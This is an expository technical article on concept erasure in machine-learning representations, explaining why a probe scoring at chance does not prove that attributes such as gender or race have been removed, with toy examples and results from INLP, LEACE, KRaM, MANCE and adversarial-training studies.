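# Can probing accuracy certify that a concept has been erased? Probes, nearest-neighbour overlap and what each shows

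## What it means to erase a concept, and how success is usually measured

Concept erasure refers to techniques for removing one attribute from the vectors that a machine-learning model produces while leaving the rest of their content intact. A language model turns each word or text into a vector, a list of numbers called its representation, and inputs with related meanings get nearby vectors. The same numbers encode many attributes at once, including topic, sentiment, part of speech and often the gender or race of the people involved. Researchers call such an attribute a concept once the data has been labelled for it.

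One reason to erase a concept is fairness. *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an organisation that wants its toxicity classifier to treat comments from different religious backgrounds alike, and could remove religion from the text vectors before training the classifier. The other main reason, described in *LEACE* (2023), is interpretability. Researchers delete a concept from a model's internal vectors to find out whether the model's behaviour depended on it.

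The field's oldest test case, still a common benchmark, is gender in word vectors. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) set up the version that later work reuses. It uses GloVe, a 2014 set of English word vectors that gives each word 300 fixed numbers. They took the 150,000 most common words and subtracted the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" to get a gender direction. They labelled the 7,500 words furthest along this direction male-biased and the 7,500 furthest the opposite way female-biased. They then added 7,500 neutral words with almost no component along the direction, and set aside 30% of the total for testing.

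In this benchmark, "gender" means a word's position along the he–she axis, computed from the vectors themselves rather than judged by annotators. Because a linear rule made the labels, a linear classifier unsurprisingly tells the two genders apart with 100% accuracy before erasure. Deleting the axis doesn't necessarily remove the gender information, because many other directions correlate with the same labels. After Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten hand-picked directions (such as he–she, man–woman and father–mother), a linear classifier still sorted the words with 80.7% accuracy.

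### The two aims

Let $x$ be the representation of an input and $a$ its concept label. The erasure function $f$ maps $x$ to the erased vector $z = f(x)$. The model that produced $x$ stays frozen. In the general setting, we don't yet know what task the erased vectors will be used for, so we can't design $f$ to preserve just the information that task needs.

Two things should then hold. $z$ should carry no information about $a$, and $z$ should keep as much of $x$ as possible. Mutual information, written $I$, puts both in one unit: it counts the bits that one quantity gives, on average, about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. With capital letters for the random variables, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues write the task as maximising

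$$I(Z;X) - I(Z;A).$$

Read literally, this formula gives untouched vectors the same score as perfectly erased ones. For the 15,000 gendered GloVe words, each equally likely, untouched vectors carry $\log_2 15{,}000 \approx 13.9$ bits about the word, including 1 bit about its gender, so they score 12.9. An ideal eraser would pair each male-biased word with a female-biased one and give both the same vector. The erased vectors would carry 12.9 bits about the word and none about gender, so they would also score 12.9. The scores match because the penalty for leaking the gender bit only cancels the credit for keeping it.

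Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, avoid the problem by making independence a condition instead of a penalty:

$$\max_f \; I(X;Z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Z \perp A.$$

Among all versions of the vectors that reveal nothing about gender, the best keeps the most of everything else. These two aims conflict when the content worth keeping is statistically tied to the concept, because no erased vector $z$ can then keep all of that content and still reveal nothing about the concept $a$.

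Neither formula is easy to evaluate on real vectors, because estimates of mutual information are often biased in high dimensions. Researchers therefore train classifiers to predict the concept and check whether they fail, which raises the question of what we can conclude from a failure.

### What "erased" can mean

A statement like "this method removes gender from GloVe" can mean several things, some much stronger than others. The weakest claim is that someone trained a particular classifier, called a probe, to predict $a$ from $z$, and it did no better than chance. This claim covers only one type of classifier, one training procedure and one dataset.

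Guardedness is a claim about a whole class of predictors, for instance all linear ones. Ravfogel and colleagues defined it in 2020 through accuracy: a set of vectors guards the concept against a class if no classifier in that class beats guessing the commonest label. *LEACE* has a version in terms of expected loss, the average penalty for bad predictions. For a class $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, it amounts to

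$$\inf_{\eta \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[L(\eta(z), a)\big] \;=\; \inf_{b} \mathbb{E}\big[L(b, a)\big]$$

for every loss function $L$ in a stated family. On the right-hand side $b$ is a constant guess, the same for every word, so the equation means that looking at $z$ doesn't help.

The accuracy and loss versions of guardedness don't quite coincide, as a toy case shows. Suppose erasure leaves a single number per word, with all female-biased words at 0, half of the male-biased words at −1 and the other half at +1. Both groups have the same average, which is enough for guardedness in the loss sense for linear predictors with convex losses (the usual kind in training). The best-fitting linear probe gives every word the same output. Yet a cut at 0.5 classifies 75% of the words correctly, and the nonlinear rule "male-biased if the distance from 0 exceeds 0.5" classifies all of them correctly.

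Statistical independence, the strongest claim about removal, means that $z$ has the same distribution for male-biased and female-biased words, so $I(Z;A) = 0$ and no predictor, however large, improves on a constant guess. Independence implies guardedness against every class, and guardedness against a class implies that every probe in that class fails by the same measure, up to sampling noise. Neither converse holds. Simai and colleagues raise this problem with existing nonlinear methods, whose results leave open whether the attribute is "removed or merely harder to recover".

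Retention, meaning how much information other than the concept survives erasure, is a separate question, and no evidence about $a$ bears on it. Researchers check it with a later task, a control concept (an attribute that should survive, probed before and after erasure), human ratings of word similarity, or the alignment score (the average share of each point's nearest neighbours that stay the same).

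### How the main erasers work

The linear methods differ mostly in how they find the directions to delete. INLP (iterative nullspace projection), the method of *Null It Out*, trains a linear classifier for gender, removes the direction that the classifier uses from the vectors, and repeats with a new classifier, for 35 rounds on GloVe. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) replaced this loop with R-LACE, a game in which a linear predictor minimises its error on the concept while a projection that removes a limited number of directions maximises that error. On GloVe, removing one direction with R-LACE brought a linear classifier's accuracy down almost to 50%, a level INLP had not reached after removing twenty. LEACE replaces iterative training with a closed-form formula for the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that gives every class the same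 average vector. Equal averages are exactly what linear guardedness requires.

Nonlinear methods aim to stop stronger probes from recovering the concept, usually with a neural network as $f$. FaRM, from *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022), trains the network to spread out vectors that share a label, so that label groups stop forming separate clumps. It measures spread by the rate-distortion function, roughly the number of bits needed to store a set of vectors to a given precision. KRaM, the method of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, weights each pair of inputs by the similarity of their labels, so it can handle continuous concepts too. It also penalises large changes in the overall volume of the vectors.

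Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train a series of encoders to directly reduce the dependence between $z$ and $a$. They measure it with HSIC, a kernel-based measure that, with a suitable kernel, is zero only when the two are independent. The objective also rewards dependence on the original $x$. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) proposed LEOPARD in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. It uses a linear projection, but training selects the projection so that the full distributions of the label groups match, not just their averages.

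### The standard probing test

Whatever the eraser, the test of removal is nearly always the same.

1. Split the labelled words into a training set and a test set, and fit $f$ on the training set.
2. Apply $f$ to every word and freeze the result. Nothing after this point changes $z$.
3. Train a new probe to predict $a$ from $z$ on the training words.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test words, preferably over several runs. Saillenfest and Lemberger average five.
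5. Compare that accuracy with chance level, the accuracy of always guessing the commonest label.

Chance accuracy depends on the data. It is 50% for telling male-biased from female-biased GloVe words, and about 33% when neutral words are added as a third class. In Bias in Bios, a collection of short online biographies labelled by gender and profession, the more common gender makes up 53.5% of the entries, so a probe with 54% accuracy barely does better than always guessing that gender.

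It matters which data the probe is tested on. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, call this check "probe-to-chance" and point out that on the data used to fit LEACE, the best-fitting linear probe outputs a constant score by construction, so its failure there is no evidence about new data. The probe has to be new as well. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained a language model against a built-in gender classifier, that classifier ended training close to random guessing, but newly trained classifiers recovered gender from the same model.

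Papers also differ in which probes they use. After INLP on GloVe, a linear classifier (a support vector machine) scored 49.3% on gender, which would suggest complete erasure, but a neural network with one hidden layer scored 85.0% on the same vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues reported both scores and said they expected the gap, since INLP is designed only to guard against linear classifiers. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use a small neural network throughout. Akbari and colleagues train several nonlinear probes and report the highest accuracy among them, which is a stricter test of erasure.

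### Two erasers that pass and keep nothing

Even the hardest version of this test has perfect solutions that nobody would want. One is the constant map, which sends every word to the same vector. A probe then has identical inputs for "uncle" and "aunt", so it can only make one guess for all words. The other replaces each word's vector with random numbers that have no connection to the word. (The numbers have to be fresh noise. A fixed table that assigns each word its own random vector is a code, and anyone with the table can look up the word and its gender.)

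A constant map and random noise both make $z$ statistically independent of $a$, which is the strongest claim about removal. It follows that $z$ is guarded against every class of probe, and that every probe performs at chance, apart from luck. Both also have $I(Z;X) = 0$. Saillenfest and Lemberger restrict their eraser to orthogonal projections partly to rule out constant maps. A constant map is easy to spot because all variation among the vectors disappears. Noise is harder to spot because the variation remains. In the GloVe results of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, the random vectors span all 300 dimensions, as the originals do.

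Their results include random vectors as a baseline, and these score best on removal. The probe predicts gender from the random vectors with 50.2% accuracy, compared with 52.6% for KRaM, the strongest of the six real erasers. The random vectors have an alignment score of 0.50, the expected value for unrelated vectors when the neighbourhood covers half the dataset, as it does here. KRaM scores 0.65.

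The contrast is greater on DIAL, a set of tweets labelled for sentiment and for whether the text is in African-American or Standard American English. The benchmark treats the dialect label as race. Sentiment is the control concept. Before erasure, probes reach 87.7% accuracy on race and 75.5% on sentiment.

| Vectors | Race accuracy | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.7% | 75.5% |
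| After KRaM | 54.0% | 72.4% |
| Random | 50.5% | 50.8% |

Noise does 3.5 points better than KRaM on race but 21.6 points worse on sentiment.

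## Why a probe at chance does not show that the concept is gone

Suppose that after erasure a new probe scores 50% on gender, on a test set with equal numbers of male-biased and female-biased words. The natural conclusion is that $z$ is independent of $a$, so nobody will be able to get gender out of these vectors. This step rests on five assumptions that papers rarely spell out:

1. No other predictor would get more out of $z$ than this probe does.
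2. Any information about $a$ in $z$ would show up as higher accuracy.
3. The probe had enough training data to find the best rule available to it.
4. The test set was large enough to tell 50% from, say, 52%.
5. Later users will have data like the test data, and no other facts to combine it with.

Any one of these can fail while the other four hold.

### When the conclusion follows

There is one case with a short proof. Let the two classes be equally common, and suppose we know the accuracy of the best possible predictor, not just that of a probe somebody trained. A predictor amounts to a region $S$ of the vector space: guess "male" inside it and "female" outside. Write $P(S)$ for the share of male-biased words whose erased vectors fall in $S$, and $Q(S)$ for the share of female-biased words. The accuracy is

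$$\tfrac12 P(S) + \tfrac12\big(1 - Q(S)\big) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big(P(S) - Q(S)\big).$$

If $z$ depends on $a$, some region $S$ contains different shares of the male-biased and female-biased words, $P(S)$ and $Q(S)$. A predictor that guesses the group with the larger share inside $S$ and the other group outside it is then more than 50% accurate. For example, if $S$ contains 30% of the male-biased words and 26% of the female-biased ones, the accuracy is 52%. If the best possible predictor gets only 50%, no such region exists, so $z$ is independent of $a$.

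The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between $P(S)$ and $Q(S)$ over all regions $S$. When the two classes are equally common, the best possible accuracy is exactly $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\mathrm{TV}$, as *Extreme classification* (2026) derives. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) uses the same identity to justify testing whether two distributions differ with a classifier. This justification requires the classifier to be close to the best possible one.

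### The wrong kind of probe

Let the erased vector have two coordinates, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each equally likely to be $-1$ or $+1$, and let the concept be the sign of their product:

$$a = \operatorname{sign}(z_1 z_2).$$

Male-biased words then sit at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and female-biased words at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Both groups have the average $(0,0)$.

*LEACE* proves that linear probes fail when the classes have equal averages. A linear probe's output at the average of some points equals the average of its outputs at those points. If the loss function is convex, the average loss over a class is therefore at least as large as the loss at the class's average point. Here the two classes have the same average point, so no linear probe can have a lower loss than a constant guess. Logistic regression, trained to its optimum, gives every word a probability of one half and scores 50%, but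 a probe that multiplies the two coordinates scores 100%.

As in the earlier example with one number per word, some linear rule still gets 75%. The line $z_1 + z_2 = -1$ separates the corner $(-1,-1)$ from the other three, and guessing "male" for that corner and "female" for the rest gets three of the four corners right. So when logistic regression scores 50%, we can't even conclude that no linear rule beats chance.

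Real vectors show a similar gap between types of probe. He et al. measured it on CelebA, a set of labelled face photographs, using AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 means no information. After LEACE, linear probes averaged at most 0.554 on new images, while small neural networks averaged at least 0.863.

### Information that accuracy misses

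Suppose 70% of the people in a dataset have label 1, so chance level is 70%. Erasure leaves a single bit, which splits the people into two equal groups. In group A 55% have label 1, and in group B 85% do. The best guess in both groups is label 1, so even the best possible predictor scores 70%.

The bit is informative all the same. People in group A are three times as likely to have label 0 as people in group B (45% against 15%). Writing $H(p)$ for the uncertainty, in bits, about a label that equals 1 with probability $p$,

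$$I(Z;A) = H(0.7) - \tfrac12\big[H(0.55) + H(0.85)\big] \approx 0.881 - 0.801 = 0.080 \text{ bits}.$$

Using the group as a score gives an AUC of about 0.68.

Accuracy rises above chance only when some value of $z$ makes the rarer label the more likely one. An identity in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) covers classes of unequal size. With $P$ and $Q$ as the distributions of $z$ among people with labels 1 and 0, the best accuracy in this dataset is

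$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \sum_z \big|\,0.7\,P(z) - 0.3\,Q(z)\,\big|.$$

The best accuracy stays at 70% as long as $0.7\,P(z)$ is at least $0.3\,Q(z)$ for every $z$, so much larger leaks are possible. Suppose 40% of the people belong to a group in which everyone has label 1, and the other 60% are evenly split between the labels. The best accuracy is still 70%, although the vectors reveal the labels of 40% of the people with certainty.

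Statisticians who use classifiers to compare distributions have met this problem too. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) attributes it to the usual definition of the best predictor as the one with the lowest overall error, and fixes it by slightly modifying the classifier. *Parallel Total Variation Distance Estimation with Neural Networks for Merging Over-Clusterings* (2019) uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so that the larger class doesn't count for more. In the example with groups A and B, predicting 0 for group A and 1 for group B gives a balanced accuracy of 68%, where chance is 50%. The probe has to be trained for balanced accuracy, because one trained for ordinary accuracy would still predict 1 for everyone and get a balanced accuracy of 50%.

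Some erasure benchmarks have unbalanced classes. In the DIAL sentiment data, as Akbari and colleagues describe it, 63% of the tweets are in Standard American English. A dialect probe that scores 63% there is weaker evidence of removal than one that scores 50% on a balanced set.

Using the probe's loss instead of its accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because the loss can also be close to chance when the accuracy is high. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes a probe that always gives the correct label slightly more than half the probability. If it gives 0.51 every time, its average loss is 0.97 bits, against 1 bit for pure guessing, which suggests near-complete erasure even though the probe's accuracy is 100%.

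### Too little training data, or training that fails

A probe of the right kind still has to learn the pattern from examples. Take two equally common classes whose vectors form round normal clouds of the same size, with centres $\Delta$ standard deviations apart. The best predictor assigns each vector to the nearer centre and has accuracy $\Phi(\Delta/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A real probe has to estimate the centres. With $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions, its accuracy is roughly

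$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sqrt{\Delta^2 + 4d/n}}\right).$$

The term $4d/n$ comes from estimation errors, which add up over the dimensions.

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) introduces an eraser that moves vectors only in directions in which natural vectors vary. Its experiments give realistic sizes for an example, with 768-dimensional image vectors and 1,200 training images per attribute. If the centres of the two classes were 0.3 standard deviations apart, the best possible accuracy would be 56.0%, but a probe trained on 1,200 images would average only about 51.1%. With 100,000 images it would reach about 55%, so a later user with more labelled data could find a leak that the original test would probably have missed.

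Training can also fail for reasons other than a lack of data. When Akbari and colleagues erased a concept with one large encoder, their neural-network probes scored at chance, but a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel got about 80% on the same vectors. After they reduced the dimension of the vectors, new neural-network probes reached a similar accuracy. The original vectors still contained the information, but in a form that was hard for the networks to learn. Akbari and colleagues therefore use both types of probe, three neural networks and seven support vector machines, and report the best score of the ten.

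### Test sets that are too small

With balanced classes and no information in $z$, a probe's test accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/n}$ on $n$ independent test examples. For 1,000 examples that is 1.6 points, so 95% of scores fall within about 3.1 points of 50%. Narrowing the range to 1 point takes about 9,600 examples:

$$n = 0.25 \times \left(\frac{1.96}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 9{,}604.$$

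Avitan and colleagues count an attribute as erased to chance if the probe's accuracy is within half a point of what always guessing the majority class would score. They test on 2,400 texts or 300 images. For balanced classes, the sampling error is about 2.0 points with the texts and 5.7 points with the images. Reducing it to half a point would take more than 38,000 examples. With 300 images, a probe whose true accuracy is 55% has about a 59% chance of scoring within the range expected from guessing.

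The way the MANCE paper selects its results adds to the problem. MANCE edits the vectors over many rounds, and for each setting the paper reports the round with the score closest to chance, among those that don't damage the control concepts too much. This favours rounds in which sampling error happened to cancel a real leak. The paper does say that its figures are measurements under a fixed probing protocol and do not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable.

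Taking the best of several probes pushes the score up instead. If ten probes were all guessing, and their errors were independent, the best would score about 52.4% on average on 1,000 examples. Probes that share a test set make similar errors, so the real effect is smaller, but a best-of-ten score slightly above 50% still isn't proof of a leak. Averaging several runs on the same test set, as Saillenfest and Lemberger do, reduces the random variation from training but not from the choice of test words.

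A 30% test split of the 15,000 gendered words in the GloVe benchmark contains about 4,500 words, which gives a sampling error of about 1.5 points. If Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used that split, KRaM's 52.6% accuracy reflects a small but detectable leak, and the 50.2% for random vectors is consistent with guessing.

Even a very precise accuracy estimate near 50% can hide serious exposure. Suppose the vectors reveal the gender of 2% of people with certainty and carry no information about anyone else's. The best possible accuracy is then $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.5 = 51\%$, only one point above chance, but the vectors would reveal the gender of 20,000 people in a database of a million.

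### Accuracy below chance

A score well below 50% on a balanced test set is evidence of leakage rather than thorough erasure, because anyone can reverse the probe's answers. If a probe is right 42% of the time, the opposite answers are right 58% of the time. By the proof above, this is possible only if the two groups have different distributions.

An eraser that overcorrects can push a probe's accuracy below chance. If it moves the female-biased words past the male-biased ones along some direction, a probe trained beforehand will get most of them wrong, while one trained afterwards will learn the reversed rule. A poor learning rule can also cause below-chance accuracy. *Extreme classification* notes that giving each point the label of its nearest training example can produce an expected accuracy below one half when the two distributions differ. Avitan and colleagues select their results by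 distance from chance in either direction, and treat below-chance values as over-erasure.

Reversing a probe's answers proves a leak only if the classes are balanced and the shortfall exceeds sampling error. If 70% of the labels are 1, a probe that ignores the vectors and guesses 1 at random 70% of the time scores only 58%. A predictor with no information can score anywhere between 30% and 70%, so a low score would be suspicious only if it were below 30%.

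The way the data is split can also produce a misleading score. Suppose there are 100 words, half of each gender, and each is held out in turn for testing while the probe trains on the other 99. The held-out word's gender is always in the minority among those 99, so a probe that guesses the more common gender in its training data, without using the vectors, scores 0%. A large test set with fixed class proportions avoids this.

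### Later users with different data

Even if we establish beyond doubt that the representation is independent of the concept in the population we tested, that may not protect people in a different population.

A hypothetical company has two departments of equal size, each with as many men as women. The erased vector is a single bit, equal to 1 for men in the first department and women in the second, and 0 for everyone else. Half of the men and half of the women have a 1, so the bit is independent of gender, and no predictor using only the bit can beat 50%. A later user applies the same eraser at a company where 90% of the staff work in the first department. Guessing "man" for 1 and "woman" for 0 is now right 90% of the time. Anyone who also knows each person's department can use the bit to identify gender with 100% accuracy at either company.

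He and colleagues give the abstract version of this example for someone who knows the second attribute. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) has a more general result about changing populations. If the population can change, no fixed representation that allows any non-trivial classification can guarantee demographic parity, the requirement that a classifier give positive decisions at the same rate in each group.

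A smaller version of the problem arises even when the population stays the same, because an eraser learns from a finite sample. He and colleagues show that LEACE generally leaves a gap between the class averages on new data. For a strong concept and vectors rescaled to unit variance in every direction, the squared gap scales with $d/n$, the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples used to fit the eraser. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that a probe's accuracy on race rose from 56.0% to 59.7% when they switched to tweets not used to train the encoder.

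### Protection against a known class of predictors

Many practitioners may not need erased vectors to be independent of the concept. A company that feeds the vectors into its own logistic regression, and shares them with nobody else, may only need to know that a linear model can't use gender. For this purpose, a linear probe at chance on enough new data looks like the right test, even if a neural network can still recover gender.

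I think this reply is sound as far as it goes, but the narrower claim has requirements of its own.

Every model that uses the vectors has to belong to the class that the protection covers, including anything that comes after the first classifier. The protection also has to hold for the measure that matters in use, which for yes-or-no decisions is closer to accuracy than to training loss.

Protection against one class of predictors often doesn't extend to a similar class. The method in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) removes a concept from the features defined by a kernel, a function that lets a linear method find curved patterns. It worked reasonably well against predictors that used the same kernel, but other nonlinear predictors still recovered gender. A different kernel, or the same kernel with different settings, defines different features, and deleting the concept from one set of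 features may not delete it from another.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell asked whether the predictions of a log-linear model, trained on guarded vectors for some other task, could reveal the concept. Log-linear models include logistic regression and its extension to many labels, softmax regression. A softmax model computes one linear score per label and picks the label with the highest score.

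If the task has two possible answers, a limit on how well linear rules predict gender also limits how much the task classifier's answers can differ between men and women. Suppose men and women are equally common and no linear rule predicts gender with accuracy above $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$. The task classifier is a linear rule, so we can use its answers as guesses about gender. If it returns "yes" for a share $p_m$ of men and $p_w$ of women, guessing "man" on every "yes" and "woman" on every "no" has accuracy $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p_m - p_w)$. This can't exceed $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$, so $p_m - p_w$ is at most $2\varepsilon$. Reversing the guesses gives the same limit when $p_w$ is larger. Ravfogel and colleagues state the bound as $4\varepsilon$ because they add the gaps for "yes" and "no". If no linear rule beats 51%, the rates of "yes" differ by at most 2 points, however unevenly men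 and women are distributed across the task's labels.

The bound requires every linear rule to have low accuracy, but equal class averages don't ensure this. In the four-corner example, logistic regression scores 50%, but the line $z_1 + z_2 = -1$ scores 75%. A task classifier that used this line could return "yes" for all the female-biased words and only half of the male-biased ones.

With more than two labels, even the original guarantee against log-linear models can fail. Suppose a softmax model has four labels, and the weights for each point towards a different corner of the same example. The highest score then identifies the corner, which determines the gender, so a second log-linear model trained on the predicted labels can recover gender completely. This is possible because picking the highest of four scores is not a linear decision, even though each choice between two labels is. Ravfogel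 and colleagues prove that the same recovery is possible for any guarded data that linear boundaries divide into regions with one concept value each, given enough labels.

If $z$ were fully independent of $a$, no later model could recover information about $a$ from it, because processing $z$ cannot add such information. Guardedness against a limited class of models does not guarantee this. The information may still be in $z$, and one model can put it into a form that the next model can use.

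They tested this on the Bias in Bios dataset, using R-LACE to erase gender from vectors produced by the language model BERT. After erasure, log-linear models predicted gender at most 2 points better than always guessing the more common gender. For 15 random pairs of professions, the predictions of classifiers trained to tell the two professions apart revealed little about gender. They then trained softmax models to assign labels that would reveal as much about gender as possible, and four to eight labels were enough to recover it almost completely.

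These labels were designed to reveal gender, so an ordinary classifier for the dataset's 28 professions might not reveal it to the same extent. The experiment still weakens an argument from earlier work that a language model's output layer can't recover a linearly erased concept because the layer is linear. The layer's scores feed into a softmax over the whole vocabulary, which has far more than eight labels.

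## Experiments that recovered concepts thought to be erased

Around 2018, adversarial training was a common way to keep race or gender out of text vectors. An encoder network turns each text into a vector, and an adversary network learns to predict the attribute from that vector. Every update to the encoder pushes the adversary's loss up. If the adversary's accuracy was near 50% at the end of training, the attribute seemed to be gone, and at least one study of private text representations reported no other test. Elazar and Goldberg also trained a new network to predict the attribute from the finished vectors.

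For race, they used 166,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets (held back for testing) from DIAL, whose labels come from an algorithm that uses an author's location and choice of words. For gender and age, they used 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets from PAN16, a dataset of 436 Twitter users whom annotators had labelled with the help of LinkedIn profiles, names and photographs. The encoder was a small recurrent network, which reads a tweet word by word. They trained it to predict either a tweet's sentiment, as shown by emojis they had removed from the text, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. Both the task labels and the attributes were balanced, so chance accuracy was 50% throughout.

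For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% early on and stayed there, and was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same training tweets. It scored 56.0% on the same development tweets. With 10,000 tweets, 95% of scores from guessing fall within about one point of 50%, so guessing does not explain the 56.0%.

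| Encoder's task | Attribute | New probe after ordinary training | New probe after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In all four cases the adversary's accuracy ended near 50%. For gender, adversarial training removed less than a fifth of a ten-point leak. The test also favoured the encoder, because the new probe was trained on the same tweets as the encoder. On unseen tweets, the race probe reached the 59.7% mentioned earlier.

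The gender and age results are less secure because PAN16 includes so few authors. Its 170,000 tweets average about 390 per author. Unless each author's tweets were all on the same side of the train/test split, a probe could have learned to recognise individual authors instead of anything general about gender or age.

Probes that average 56% accuracy can still recover race much more reliably from some tweets than from others. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment with ten random seeds. At least nine of the ten probes agreed on the label for 946 development tweets, and that label was correct for 776 of them (82%). Many of these tweets contained words or constructions typical of one dialect, such as "Naw". Their words also tended to be rarer than those in tweets on which the probes split evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words received too few training updates to lose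 their association with race.

### Why the adversary missed what a new probe found

Write $\theta$ for the encoder's parameters, $\phi$ for the adversary's, and $L(\theta,\phi)$ for the adversary's loss. Removing the attribute requires an encoder for which even the best adversary has a high loss:

$$\max_\theta \min_\phi L(\theta,\phi).$$

At each step, joint training changes $\phi$ a little to lower $L$ and $\theta$ a little to raise it, so the encoder adapts only to the adversary's current parameters. The loss at those parameters may be far above the minimum over $\phi$. A new probe, trained to convergence on a frozen encoder, gives a better estimate of that minimum.

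A toy example shows how large the difference can be. Let the encoder output one number, $z = s\,a$, where $a$ is $+1$ or $-1$ for the two groups and $s$ is a parameter of the encoder. The adversary guesses the sign of $wz$, so it is right for everyone when $sw > 0$ and wrong for everyone when $sw < 0$. With logistic loss and very small steps, the two parameters change at the rates

$$\dot w = g\,s, \qquad \dot s = -g\,w,$$

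where $g$ is positive. The point $(s,w)$ therefore moves in a circle around the origin. The adversary is right for a quarter-turn, wrong for the next, and so on. If $s$ and $w$ are small, its accuracy averages about 50% over time. Yet $z$ reveals the group completely at every moment except when $s$ passes through zero. If we stop training and freeze $s$, a new classifier only has to learn its sign, and then it scores 100%.

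This lag can't fully explain the Twitter results. Elazar and Goldberg tried resetting the adversary every few epochs, and also giving it a head start before the encoder responded, but neither helped. Making the adversary larger didn't help for sentiment and race either. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new probe's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn its main task.

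Another experiment tested whether the encoder had removed the concept only from the tweets it was trained on. If so, probes trained on 90% of those tweets should have scored 50%, or chance, on the remaining 10%. They scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the concept could still be partly recovered even from the training tweets.

### Nonlinear probes on linearly erased vectors

Later erasure methods mostly work on frozen vectors, so the encoder doesn't change during erasure. A nonlinear probe that succeeds after INLP or LEACE shows how much information they leave behind, but it doesn't contradict their guarantees, which cover only linear probes.

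Avitan and colleagues measured this on 13 language models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They took vectors from each model's middle layer and erased three concepts: gender (using the Bias in Bios data), the safety of a response, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This gave 39 combinations of model and concept. For each method, they averaged only the results where accuracy on a control concept fell by at most one point.

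A new neural-network probe scored 18.3 points above chance after LEACE, 14.1 after INLP and 9.5 after IGBP, a nonlinear method that repeatedly trains a neural-network probe and moves each vector towards the probe's decision boundary.

The results behind these averages vary widely. In four of the 13 models, the probe detected no sycophancy after LEACE. In Mistral-7B, it still detected sycophancy with 92.0% accuracy, where chance was 55.1%. After INLP, another linear method, its accuracy on the same model was only 0.3 points above chance. This is probably because LEACE only makes the class averages equal, whereas INLP deletes whole directions, including any difference in how the classes spread along them.

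Avitan and colleagues also tried to remove differences in spread between the two classes directly. After applying LEACE, they deleted the two directions in which the classes' variances differed most. Their full method, MANCE++, then adds the nonlinear rounds of MANCE. The table gives the probe's average accuracy over the 13 models, with MANCE++ limited to five points of damage to the control concept.

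| Concept | Chance level | LEACE | LEACE and two more directions | MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |

Linear deletion was almost enough for sycophancy once it dealt with variances as well as averages. The same procedure left 14.8 points for a nonlinear probe to recover on gender and 11.5 on safety. How much a linear eraser leaves behind therefore depends heavily on how the model represents the concept.

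Some of the scores at chance are probably failures of the probe. On gender in Gemma-3-12B, the probe scored 53.9% after LEACE, the same as always guessing the more common gender. After two more directions were deleted, a new probe scored 60.6%. Deleting directions can't add information, so the vectors must have carried at least as much information about gender before the deletion, and the first probe missed it.

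A score that exactly equals the share of texts with the most common label suggests that the probe gave every text that label. This can happen because there is nothing left to find or because training stopped too early. The measuring probe has 128 hidden units and trains for at most 200 steps, while the probes MANCE uses to guide its erasure have 512 units and train for 800 steps. Part of the test is therefore weaker than the probes MANCE has already trained against, and its scores are best read as lower bounds on leakage.

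### What earlier nonlinear erasers left behind

Akbari and colleagues tested whether methods designed to resist nonlinear probes did so. They compared their own eraser, Obliviator, with FaRM, KRaM, INLP, kSAL and AdS. kSAL uses a kernel to find and delete the nonlinear features most strongly tied to the concept, and AdS fine-tunes the language model itself against an adversary. The vectors came from BERT, either as originally trained or after fine-tuning for the main task.

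None of the earlier methods brought the strongest of the ten probes down to chance. On the fine-tuned vectors, even after the best method was applied, that probe's accuracy was still 12 points above chance for race in DIAL-Mention, 13 for race in DIAL-Sentiment, and 14 for gender in Bias in Bios. On the frozen vectors, the gaps were 12, 9 and 8 points. Taking the highest of ten scores inflates the result a little, but not by 8 to 14 points on datasets of this size.

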